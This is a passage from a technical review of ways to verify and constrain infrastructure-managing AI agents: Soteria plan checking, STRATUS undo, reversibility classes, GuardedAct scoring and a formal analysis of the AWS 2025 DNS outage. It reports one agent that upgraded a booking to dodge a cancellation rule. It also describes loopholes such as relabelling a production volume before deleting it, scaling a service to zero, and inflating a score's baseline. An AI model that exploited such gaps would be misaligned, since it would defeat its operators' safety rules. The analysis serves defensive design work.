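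The experiment doesn't show how much the plan adds to the monitor, because no configuration used the monitor alone. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which checks calls without a plan. It succeeded in 50% of the tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini, while Soteria succeeded in 60% and 62%. That suggests the plan helps agents recover from blocked calls, but the two systems also differ in other ways. For example, AgentSpec let some violations through.

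### The cost of checking plans

The agent writes a new plan after every message from the customer, which raised Opus's average cost per airline task from $0.32 to $0.80. Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per message, depending on the model, and less than eight seconds in 99% of cases. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria reduced Opus's cost from $0.97 to $0.43. He and colleagues attribute the saving to fewer wasted steps, though Opus also completed fewer of the tasks. An infrastructure change also usually starts from a single request, so a few seconds of planning should rarely matter.

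Lengthening a plan or adding a server can multiply the number of states in a model. According to Dantas and colleagues, the time needed to check a temporal logic formula grows in proportion to the number of states and can grow exponentially with the formula's length. Fixed workflows are easier to check, and one tool in their survey, AgentProof, checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. But it can't check a plan that an agent invents while working. Soteria uses sub-plans to limit this growth, which kept its typical plan to eight states. Dafny's solver had ten seconds per state to reach a verdict.

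Verifying several agents at once is harder still. Checking a system composed of many agents is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. When agents can't see one another's internal state, some questions about what they can achieve together are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer all of them. Soteria verifies a single agent's plan, so it doesn't catch conflicts between two agents' plans.

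### Rules that say less than the policy

He and colleagues wrote 98 rules for the three benchmarks. A language model drafted the formulas and people checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. The checking was necessary because automatic translation into formal languages is often wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a PDDL benchmark on which the best specially trained model translated only 34.2% of the problems with the right meaning. For temporal logic, one tool got between 44.4% and 86.1% right, depending on how it resolved ambiguities.

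The first check missed some errors, and the researchers corrected and added rules while auditing the results. At least one discrepancy remains in the published list. The airline's policy grants $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the published formula accepts either amount in either case. An agent could therefore pay $100 for a delay and still count as fully compliant.

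Toolathlon's list includes six rules for Kubernetes, although He and colleagues selected tasks on files, documents and the command line. One rule forbids deleting anything in a namespace (a named section of a Kubernetes system) whose name contains "prod", so a production namespace called "live" is unprotected. Another allows an agent to run anywhere from 0 to 500 copies of a program, so the agent could shut down the whole service without breaking the rule by choosing 0.

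An agent can also change the facts that a rule depends on. In one unguarded run, GPT-5.4-mini had to cancel two airline reservations. It upgraded one to business class, which qualifies for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the run full marks. He et al. call the upgrade an unintended workaround and point out that Soteria would have blocked the cancellation until the agent had checked for flown segments. But none of the 24 airline rules forbids the upgrade. Once the agent had made that check and looked up the reservation again, the cancellation would have satisfied them all.

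An infrastructure agent could similarly relabel a production volume as "staging" and then delete it under a rule that protects only production. The operator could close this route with one more formula, which forbids deleting any volume whose label the agent has changed during the same task:

∀ d: delete_volume. ¬∃ x: set_label. x ≺ d ∧ x.volume = d.volume

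## Undoing changes that make things worse: STRATUS

A verifier can prove a plan safe before execution, as Soteria does, only if it has a correct description of what each tool does. During an outage nobody has one, because part of the system has stopped working as its operators expected. A website may be failing because of a wrong port number, a full disk or a fault in another service. A restart might fix one of these and make another worse, and often the only way to find out is to try it.

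A gate that enforces safety invariants can even block repairs. The proof that such a gate works assumes that the system starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, but an outage may start in one that violates it. Suppose all three web servers have crashed. Restarting one leaves only one running, which still breaks the two-server rule, so the gate blocks the restart. It would block any repair that brings the servers back one at a time.

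A weaker rule is that no repair may leave the system worse than it was before. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) formalises this rule as transactional no-regression and builds a group of agents around it. The agents try a repair, measure the result, and undo the repair if it made things worse.

### Four agents and an undo stack

STRATUS repairs services that run on Kubernetes. It divides the work among four agents:

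- The **detection agent** reads logs, performance data and records of individual requests, and reports failures.
- The **diagnosis agent** looks for the faulty component and the cause.
- The **mitigation agent** plans a repair and runs the commands.
- The **undo agent** reverses the commands of a failed attempt.

A state machine written as ordinary code decides which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents can only run commands that read the system. After each mitigation attempt, STRATUS checks whether the original alert has cleared, whether user requests succeed, and whether all components are healthy. If any check fails, the undo agent restores the earlier state, a language model writes down what went wrong, and the mitigation agent uses those notes to try again, up to nine times.

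STRATUS records the previous state of each Kubernetes object that a command changes and puts the record on a stack. The undo agent takes records off the top, so it reverses the latest change first. Kubernetes suits this method because it continually adjusts the running system to match a stored description, so restoring the old description is often enough to undo a change.

STRATUS blocks commands it can't reverse, such as deleting a namespace, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume. It also blocks loops, pipes and chained commands, so it only has to check single Kubernetes commands.

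Chen and colleagues include one complete run in their paper. The test had removed a hotel booking service's storage classes, the settings that tell Kubernetes what software should create a disk. This left six databases waiting for disks. On its first attempt, the agent created one storage class but named the wrong disk software. Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change that field later, so a corrected version would have clashed with the faulty one. The undo agent deleted the faulty class. On the second attempt, the agent looked up which disk software was available and created all six classes. Five minutes later, every test request succeeded.

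The undo agent in this run is a language model instructed to call a rollback tool until nothing is left to undo. An ordinary loop would do the same job without the risk that the model stops early.

### Transactional no-regression

The rule needs a measure of how bad a state is. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|,

where A is the set of active alerts, V the set of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and L the set of unhealthy machines. The weights can be any positive numbers. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

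A transaction is a sequence of commands that the mitigation agent runs as one attempt. STRATUS records the state before it, s_pre, and measures the state after it, s_post. It keeps the changes if the system hasn't crashed and

μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre).

Otherwise it undoes them. The formal model makes three assumptions:

- **One writer.** Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- **Faithful undo.** After a failed transaction, undo restores s_pre exactly.
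- **Limited length.** A transaction contains at most K commands. Chen and colleagues set K to 20.

Let b be the severity when the detection agent first reports the failure. We can prove by induction that the severity never exceeds b in any state between transactions. At the start, the severity is b. Reading the system doesn't change it. If STRATUS keeps a transaction, the severity afterwards is no higher than before, so it is still at most b. If STRATUS undoes the transaction, the system returns to its earlier state, which had a severity of at most b.

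The proof uses the assumptions about writers and undo, but not the limit on length, which restricts how long the system can spend in the middle of an attempt. Chen and colleagues set the limit at 20 commands based on how many an agent needs, since success rates levelled off at about 15 steps. They did not measure how much harm 20 commands can do.

Like the gate's proof, this one doesn't cover changes that the agents didn't make, which are common during an outage. If the original fault spreads to another database while the diagnosis agent is reading logs, the severity can rise above b even though no agent caused it. STRATUS may also keep a harmful repair because traffic happened to fall at the same time, or undo a good one because another machine broke. An engineer who makes changes with separate credentials can cause the same mistakes.

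Total crashes are another weak point. STRATUS sends its undo commands through Kubernetes, so it can't undo anything while Kubernetes itself is down.

### Harm during an attempt

Transactional no-regression doesn't limit the severity inside a transaction. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with invented values:

| Attempt | Severity before, during and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | kept |
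| Stop a service, upgrade it, start three copies | 15 → 22 → 11 | kept |
| The same upgrade with a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | undone, back to 15 |

The upgrade in the second row stops every copy of the service before it starts the new ones. This breaks the two-server rule by leaving no copies running, yet STRATUS keeps the result. The intermediate values that Chen and colleagues call "hidden" are hidden only from the other agents, and customers still get error messages. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which proposes an architecture for automated recovery, similarly warns that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it.

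The rule therefore resembles an end-state check after every transaction more than a safety invariant. An operator who needs both could add a gate that checks each command inside the transaction. For a service already below two servers, the gate could forbid any command that reduces the number further.

### What the severity measure misses

The measure covers only what someone has chosen to monitor. Deleting a database's backups, as happened at PocketOS, raises no alert as long as the database works. Opening a firewall to the whole internet can even lower the measured severity if the firewall was blocking legitimate requests.

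The weighted sum also allows trades that an operator might reject. Suppose all three weights are 1 and an outage involves five alerts and one broken agreement, for a severity of 6. A repair clears four minor alerts but breaks two more agreements. The severity falls to 4, so STRATUS keeps the repair although more customers are now affected. A large enough weight on broken agreements would prevent this trade, but someone has to choose that weight before the outage.

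Some damage also appears too late for STRATUS to catch. In the printed run, it waited between 15 seconds and five minutes before checking its work. A repair that introduces a slow memory leak will probably pass that check, and the next transaction will record the leaking system as the state to return to.

### Results on AIOpsLab and ITBench

AIOpsLab and ITBench are benchmarks that run small cloud systems, introduce faults and ask an agent to fix them. Chen and colleagues compared STRATUS with each benchmark's own agent. The table gives the percentage of repair problems solved, first by the benchmark's agent and then by STRATUS.

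| Model | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.2 → 69.2 | 9.2 → 50.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7 → 23.1 | no figure → 19.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 15.4 → 23.1 | 5.7 → 28.0 |

According to the abstract, STRATUS succeeds at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. The table supports this, but the smallest gaps are nine problems solved against six with GPT-4o and three against two with Llama 3.3. The success rate also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. STRATUS solved 69.2% of the AIOpsLab problems at temperature zero, but between 33.3% and 56.4% at the four other settings tested. The figures for ITBench's own agent come from an earlier paper, not from a side-by-side run with STRATUS.

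To find out what undo contributed, Chen and colleagues removed parts of STRATUS and ran it again with GPT-4o. Costs are averages per problem.

| Version | AIOpsLab | Cost | ITBench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.2% | $0.88 | 50.0% | $6.11 |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | $0.93 | 50.0% | $5.13 |
| No retries | 15.4% | $0.16 | 11.1% | $0.72 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. Without undo, changes left over from one repair interfered with the next, as the faulty storage class would have done. On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight ITBench problems, restarting the affected programs removed the fault because the benchmark didn't apply it to the new copies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting that survives a restart.

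The gain on AIOpsLab may not come from the formal rule. An unused storage class raises no alert, so it would probably have been kept under the rule. STRATUS removed it because the attempt had failed to end the outage, and requiring an attempt to end the outage is stricter than requiring it not to make things worse. The results are also limited evidence of safety because they include success, time, steps and cost, but not how often an attempt made the system worse or how often undo failed.

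STRATUS took about 14 minutes per AIOpsLab problem with GPT-4o, while the benchmark's own agent took under four minutes and cost $0.21. Running STRATUS on the storage-class problem cost $6.70, more than half its total for all 13 problems. These amounts are small compared with the cost of an engineer's time, but making an outage ten minutes longer may be a significant drawback.

The models date from 2024, and the benchmarks are easy by current standards. The *SREGym* paper (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes the tasks in AIOpsLab and ITBench as oversimplified. Its newer benchmark has 90 problems, including hardware faults and unrelated disturbances that distract the agent. Clark, Su and colleagues tested STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, along with two coding agents. The combinations of agent and model fixed between 40.4% and 78.5% of the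 problems.

SREGym also includes metastable failures, which continue after their trigger is gone. In one, a service's requests time out after 50 milliseconds and are retried up to 30 times. A brief load on the processor makes requests time out, and the retries then keep the system overloaded. If an agent's command set off such a failure, the undo agent could reverse the command and restore every recorded object but still leave the site down, because the stack doesn't contain the retries.

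There is little evidence from real operations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back an agent's actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Five classes of reversibility

In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state before it, as *POLAR* (2026) explains. Many useful actions are not reversible in this sense, so in 1987 database researchers introduced the saga, a looser idea that pairs each step of a long transaction with a compensating step. For example, a refund compensates for a payment, although both remain on the bank statement.

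Few agent systems offer either. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. Even fewer had a mechanism for undoing effects on the outside world.

*POLAR* also objects that STRATUS builds its undo sequence from the commands it has run, so people can review the sequence only afterwards. An operator may prefer to know before an action whether anyone can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for this purpose:

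| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing outside the agent changes | act freely |
| R1, restorable | the agent can restore the exact earlier state | act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | a known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time |
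| R4, irreversible | nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | never act alone |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. STRATUS aims to meet the first two conditions for Kubernetes objects. It can't ensure the third, because customers use the service during a repair. Waghmare and Sufi also put changes to availability in R3, so stopping every copy of a service, as in STRATUS's upgrade example, would require approval each time.

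Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help label 536 tools that agents can call. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels, again with AI suggestions, and gave 148 ratings, 75 of which matched the original label. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, he agreed on one and rated the others as harder to reverse. They don't treat this as a measure of accuracy, but it suggests that people easily overestimate what they can restore.

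The classes didn't reduce interruptions either. Across 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, the researchers' gate would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times if every write had required it.

### Undo can erase other people's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo procedures directly. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and in some cases a colleague then edited it too. The researchers compared three ways of removing the agent's edit, with four files in each case.

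| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | works | works | works |
| In another paragraph | erases the colleague's edit | leaves the file alone | removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | erases the colleague's edit | leaves the file alone | leaves the file alone |

Restoring the saved copy always produced the exact original, so it would satisfy STRATUS's assumption of faithful undo, but it also destroyed any work the colleague had done. The same thing happened in databases when an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but lost the row.

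Some of the usual undo commands didn't restore the original state. In Git, the standard way to reverse a commit (a saved set of changes) lost the information that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, the same kind of command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In the SQLite database, the tool saved each update permanently before it returned, so a later rollback command had nothing to reverse.

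A safer undo first checks whether the data has changed since the agent's update. In SQLite, the researchers reversed an update only if the row still contained the value that the agent had written. This preserved later edits to other rows, and left the row itself alone if someone had since changed it. A person then has to resolve the conflict, which seems better than silently deleting a customer's booking.

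STRATUS prevents its own agents from writing at the same time, but customers continue to write data. Suppose a repair installs a version that stores new bookings in a different format. The old version can't read those bookings if it is restored, and restoring the whole database would delete them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and interactions with outside systems may need more than a simple undo.

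*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. For example, if one agent moves traffic to a new server and another then removes the old one, undoing the first change would send the traffic to a server that no longer exists.

### The GuardedAct score

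An operator can also combine a repair's expected damage and its reversibility into a single score. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) introduces GuardedAct, which uses such a score to decide which repairs an agent may carry out alone. A language model proposes repairs from a fixed list of five types. A simulator with simple stand-ins for the real services replays five minutes of recent data and predicts each repair's effects over one minute.

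The predicted damage, or blast radius, of a repair a is

B(a) = Σ w(s)·p(s | a),

summed over the services within three steps of the target in the network of dependencies. Here w(s) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated minute in which it becomes much slower or returns many more errors. If a repair disrupts one service with weight 0.8 for a quarter of the minute and another with weight 0.5 for a tenth, B is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25.

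The score, called rollback confidence, is

RC = 1 − (B / B_max)·(1 − r),

where B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident, and r is a fixed reversibility value for the type of repair. Repairs that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and a person reviews the rest.

A restart has r = 0.10, because it is hard to reverse. With 40% of the largest blast radius, it scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and runs automatically. A configuration rollback has r = 0.90. Even with the largest blast radius, it scores 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.90 and also runs. Rearranging the formula gives the limit for each type:

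| Repair | r | Runs automatically if B is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier configuration | 0.90 | 100% of B_max |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 57% |
| Drain a server | 0.20 | 50% |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% |

So the gate never stops a configuration rollback, whatever damage the simulator predicts. An old configuration can still be dangerous, for example if other services now depend on the new one.

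B_max comes from the current proposals, so the score measures damage only relative to them. If a restart with B = 0.2 is the only proposal, its blast radius is the largest, so it scores 0.10 and goes to a person. If the model also proposes a disastrous repair with B = 2, the same restart scores 0.91 and runs, though it is no safer than before. A model that proposes one terrible option can therefore get its other options approved, even if nobody intended this.

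The values of r are also rough. Cai and colleagues set them using 30 hand-labelled recovery records, an average of six for each type of repair. Every restart gets the same value, whether the program holds no data or thousands of unfinished orders. A repair can score 0.90 because it looks mild beside the alternatives in a simulation, because its type was usually easy to reverse, or because of some mixture of the two, so the score doesn't mean that 90% of such repairs can be undone.

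Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a small social network with five kinds of fault, running each 100 times.

| Method | Recovered | Healthy services harmed | Successful rollbacks | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts freely | 64.0% | 25.6% | 55% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 62% | 0% |
| Model limited to five repair types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 70% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 35% |

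GuardedAct did best on harm and recovery, and the simulation added only about eight seconds. But more than half of the reduction in harm came from limiting the model to five types of repair, which requires no score. GuardedAct also sent 35% of its actions to people, help the other methods didn't have.

The results on the gate itself are hard to reconcile. Removing it lowered the recovery rate by 14 to 20 percentage points, but weakening it by reducing the threshold to 0.3 raised the rate to 94%. Cai and colleagues report harm below 4% for thresholds between 0.55 and 0.70, but 5.2% in the main results, which use a threshold of 0.6. They may have measured harm differently in the two places. Until someone explains these differences, the experiment is weak evidence that this particular formula works.

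Even with GuardedAct, one rollback in ten failed, but STRATUS's proof assumes that none do. STRATUS retried at least five times on more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems, with an undo before each retry. If each undo worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, five undos would all succeed in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵).

An operator could replace the score with two separate conditions: the predicted damage must stay within a fixed limit, and the undo must succeed in a rehearsal. In the rehearsal, the agent would run the repair and its reversal on a copy of the system while test users keep adding data. The repair would pass only if the system recovered and the new data survived.

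## A correct design and a stale plan: the AWS outage of October 2025

Conventional automation, not an AI agent, caused the AWS outage of October 2025. The outage matters for agents because this automation wrote and applied plans, and it broke an invariant its designers had assumed, that nothing deletes the plan in use. Each plan described a good configuration and would have passed a check on its own. The fault arose because two programs were applying different plans at the same time.

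The outage began at 06:48 UTC on 20 October in US-EAST-1, AWS's region in northern Virginia. For almost three hours, clients could not connect to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the effects on other services lasted until 21:20. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a talk that Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave later that year, adds more detail.

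### A Planner, three Enactors and a clean-up

A program connecting to DynamoDB first looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, each with its own address, that spread requests over the servers behind them. DNS picks a load balancer at random, favouring those with more capacity. Capacity and traffic keep changing, so AWS uses software to update the DNS records.

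One program, the Planner, monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a DNS plan, a text file that lists the load balancers and their weights for every endpoint (a name customers can use to reach the service). Like a Terraform file, a DNS plan describes the desired result rather than the steps to reach it.

A second program, the Enactor, installs the latest DNS plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors do this independently in separate parts of the region, so updates continue if one fails. For each endpoint, an Enactor creates a new set of records and then points the public name to that set. In the same transaction, it points a rollback record to the previously active plan, so an operator can restore it quickly. After updating all the endpoints, the Enactor runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just installed. Without the clean-up, Route 53 might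 eventually run out of space for records.

The Enactors take turns using a lock for each endpoint. The lock is a text record in Route 53 that contains the holder's name and an expiry time. Each batch of changes starts by deleting this record exactly as the Enactor last saw it and recreating it. Route 53 applies either the whole batch or none of it, so if another Enactor has taken the lock, the deletion fails and nothing changes. An Enactor that fails to get the lock waits and tries again.

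The lock worked correctly throughout the outage, but it only stopped two Enactors from writing to the same endpoint at once. To avoid installing an old plan, each Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one installed. It did this once, before starting on the first endpoint, and did not check again after waiting for a lock.

### How the address record became empty

Craig Howard explained the failure with made-up plan numbers. The table uses his numbers and calls the Enactors X, Y and Z.

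| Step | Event | The endpoint points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X starts on plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than the installed plan | an earlier plan |
| 2 | X repeatedly fails to get the lock, while the others install newer plans | newer plans |
| 3 | Y finishes installing plan 145 and starts the clean-up | 145 |
| 4 | X gets the lock and installs plan 110 | 110 |
| 5 | Y's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old | **nothing** |
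| 6 | Z tries to install plan 146 and fails | **nothing** |

The second step was unusual, because the Enactors normally fail to get a lock about equally often. The team had accepted that an old plan might briefly replace a newer one, since the next update would correct it, but had not considered that the old plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete.

After the fifth step, DNS answered each lookup with an empty list and no error message. Craig Howard says the outage would still have been large but would have ended quickly if the Enactors could have installed the next plan. But each installation also had to set the rollback record to the current plan, and the code could not handle a current plan that no longer existed. None of the three Enactors could install the next plan, so people had to repair the records by hand.

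Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that this was the real bug and that the race between the Enactors only exposed it. If someone had deleted the active plan's record by mistake, the Enactors would have stopped the same way. Copying the name of a missing plan into the rollback record should have been harmless, because the next update would have replaced it. AWS has not shown the code or explained why the copy failed. Perhaps Route 53 rejected an attempt to create a pointer to a missing record, which would have cancelled the whole transaction.

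The objection is right about the length of the DynamoDB outage, but the race still emptied the record. A specification would need two requirements to cover both faults. The first is a safety invariant that an endpoint always has at least one address. The second is a liveness property, in Lamport's sense, that if an endpoint ever becomes empty, the next plan restores it. Proving the invariant does not establish the liveness property, because the proof covers only states in which the endpoint has an address.

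The repair took longer because the team's tools depended on a working Enactor. Hundreds of alarms went off, and engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Tired people found the plans' long random identifiers hard to compare. The engineers had identified the problem by 07:38 and restored the records at 09:25. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as the cached empty DNS answers expired.

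Some systems that depended on the records did not recover when the records were restored. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, manages its physical servers through leases that its software must renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. Many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and all the leases were back by 12:28.

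### Two executors and three servers

The same fault can occur in the three-server upgrade. Suppose one executor is about to drain A and another is about to drain B. Both use the guarded version of *drain*, which requires all three servers to be in traffic, but each counts the servers in one step and drains in the next.

| Step | Executor 1 | Executor 2 | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | counts three | | 3 |
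| 2 | | counts three | 3 |
| 3 | drains A | | 2 |
| 4 | | drains B | **1** |

The earlier proof about guarded draining treated the count and the drain as one step. If they are separate, the two executors' four steps can happen in 4!/(2!)² = 6 orders. In four of these, both executors count before either drains, and the site is left with one server. In the other two, the second executor counts only two servers and stops.

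On a real system the harmful orderings may be very rare, because an executor usually drains a server milliseconds after counting. Craig Howard says a unit test could run a million times without producing the sequence of events behind the outage. A model checker would find this violation after four steps, however unlikely.

Each executor needs to hold the lock from the time it starts counting servers until it has drained one. If the lock covered only the draining, both executors could count three servers, and then one could drain A and the other B, each taking the lock in turn. The Enactors likewise checked before taking the lock and wrote while holding it.

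Language-model agents are likely to leave longer gaps than conventional programs between reading a system's state and acting on it. An agent may read the number of servers, spend a minute writing its next command and then wait an hour for a person to approve it. By the time the person approves the command, the number of servers may have changed.

### The Spin and TLA+ models

Ten days after the outage, Younas (2025) rebuilt the race for the model checker Spin in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*. The model runs one Planner and two Enactors as separate processes. The Planner sends numbered plans through a channel. An Enactor receives one, compares it with the active plan, installs it and deletes much older plans.

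Younas first wrote an invariant that described the failure closely. It says that if the active plan is older than the newest one ever installed, DNS must still work. After rereading AWS's summary, he added a simpler one:

always (if a plan is active, that plan has not been deleted).

Spin found essentially the same counterexample for both invariants. The faster Enactor installs plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, but keeps plan 3 because it is not old enough. The slower Enactor, which had checked plan 3 earlier, now installs it over plan 4. The faster Enactor then continues its cleanup and deletes plan 3. Spin had stored 23,201 states when it reported the violation of the first invariant, which is too many to work through by hand but few for a model checker.

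For *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) had ChatGPT translate Younas's model into TLA+. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work as a single action, so the race could not occur. A model checker would have found no violation in this version, even though AWS's real system could violate the invariant. When Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, installing it and cleaning up, the violation appeared with the invariant unchanged. Anyone who uses a language model to write a formal model should check which steps it has combined, because a real system may be interrupted between them.

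Younas repaired his model by making the problematic statements atomic, which means that no other process can act between them. It is enough to combine the comparison and the installation, as a short proof shows. Let a be the number of the active plan, and suppose an Enactor can install plan p only if p > a at that moment. Then a never decreases. An Enactor that has installed plan m deletes only plans older than m when it cleans up. Since a was m at that point and has not decreased,

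deleted plan < m ≤ a,

so the clean-up cannot delete the active plan. Nor can an Enactor install a plan that has already gone, because every deleted plan is older than a and every newly installed plan is newer. The clean-up can therefore remain a separate step.

This rule would prevent operators from deliberately returning to an older plan, which the rollback record exists to allow. An operator could instead roll back by reissuing the old plan's contents under a new number. The proof would still hold, and a delayed Enactor could not treat its own old plan as an authorised rollback.

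Both models rest on guesses about AWS's system. Younas had no access to internal designs and used two Enactors where AWS has three. He also had to choose how old a plan must be before the clean-up deletes it. Demirbas assumes that AWS split the Enactor's work to make it faster. Craig Howard gives a different reason for the part of the design he discusses. He says the team avoided locks that cover several endpoints because they would have made the system more complex.

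The models also reproduce only the first half of the failure. In Younas's code, an Enactor that receives a newer plan after the deletion installs it, and DNS works again. The code has no equivalent of the rollback record that blocked this repair at AWS. Checking the model for recovery could therefore have wrongly suggested that the AWS system would recover without human intervention.

### A correct design and changed code

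AWS had used TLA+ for years, including on DynamoDB. In the TLA+ mailing list discussion *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, Markus Kuppe quotes a 2022 Amazon paper saying that engineers specified the database's core replication protocol in TLA+ and check new features that affect it. But nobody had modelled the software that managed DNS.

After the outage, the DynamoDB team wrote a TLA+ model, starting from old design documents and code comments. Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, helped them write the model and formulate invariants. The model checker found no fault in the original design, but the code had since diverged from it in small details, and these changes had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that a formal model made at design time would not have caught the bug, because the bug did not exist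 yet.

At DynamoDB, the program's logic no longer matched its design. This differs from the configuration drift that Terraform users face, in which live settings diverge from the files. A team could verify a design and then lose the protection of that proof through a series of code edits that each look harmless.

The claim that the original design was correct is plausible but hard for outsiders to assess. AWS has not published the model or the changes that introduced the race. The team also reconstructed the design after the outage, partly from documents that may have left out details such as where one step ends and the next begins. Combining steps in a model can hide this kind of race, as ChatGPT's translation showed.

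The team then gave Amazon Q the model and the code that had been running on the day of the outage, and asked where they differed. Some differences were deliberate simplifications, such as the model's fixed queue of plans, whereas the real Planner keeps producing new ones. Others were the changes that had caused the race condition. The engineers corrected the code and repeated the comparison, and Amazon Q reported that the problem was gone.

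Such a comparison is useful, but it proves much less than model checking, because the assistant reads two texts and may overlook a difference. When Amazon Q analysed the logs earlier, it identified a failure at 06:49:33 as the start of the trouble, although the outage had begun at 06:48. It had presented an effect as the cause, and an engineer had to catch the mistake.

Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes two methods that connect a specification more directly to running code. One, PObserve, reads a system's logs and checks whether the recorded behaviour is possible under its formal specification. If the specification had required plan numbers to increase, PObserve could have flagged any earlier cases in which an old plan briefly replaced a newer one, which nobody had reason to investigate because they did no harm. But PObserve checks events after they happen,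 so it would have reported the deletion too late to prevent it.

The other method, deterministic simulation, runs the actual program in a simulator that controls the order of events. A test could delay one Enactor until the others had installed 35 newer plans and then let it continue, instead of waiting for that timing to occur by chance. It would also test the current code, including every edit made since the design. But passing the tests does not prove that untested orders are safe.

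### Was the invariant obvious only in hindsight?

Younas acknowledges that he already knew what had gone wrong. His first invariant would have been odd to write before the outage, and he took the second from AWS's description of the failure. On the mailing list, Felipe writes that checking DNS records and then updating them in a separate step had worked for so long that nobody expected a problem. The DynamoDB team had more experience with formal methods than most organisations but did not model this system.

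Surfing Complexity argues more broadly that five parts of the system contributed to the outage, although each was there to improve reliability: the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record. The failures that cause trouble are those that engineers couldn't imagine, and so didn't protect against, when they added such mechanisms.

But the hindsight objection is weak for the invariant, because an engineer can write an invariant without imagining the failure. "Never delete something that is in use" is a familiar rule in programming, and "DynamoDB always has an address" describes the purpose of the DNS system. An engineer could have written either without thinking about delayed Enactors, and the model checker would have searched for a sequence of events that violated it.

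It is stronger on the choice of what to model. Someone had to suspect that a program for updating DNS records deserved a formal model, then include the clean-up, which looks like housekeeping, and allow interruptions between an Enactor's steps. Craig Howard now recommends formal models for "consensus algorithms in disguise", meaning systems whose parts have to agree on something although nobody designed them with that in mind. Three Enactors that must agree on the current plan fit this description, as do several agents that work on one cloud account. Operators can use the description to choose which systems to model before an outage occurs.

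### Making the check and the write one step

An executor can guard against a stale check by repeating the check just before it writes. If X had compared its plan with the active one after it got the lock, it would have found plan 145 installed and discarded plan 110. Repeating the check leaves less time for another executor to install a newer plan before the write, but rules this out only if the first executor still holds the lock when its write takes effect. Locks like DynamoDB's expire so that a crashed Enactor can't block the others forever. An executor that pauses between checking and writing can therefore lose its lock without detecting it.

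A conditional update avoids this problem, because the system that stores the data makes the check as part of the write. Suppose X saw the endpoint pointing to plan 109 when it made its first check. It could then send this request:

replace 109 with 110, but only if the endpoint still points to 109.

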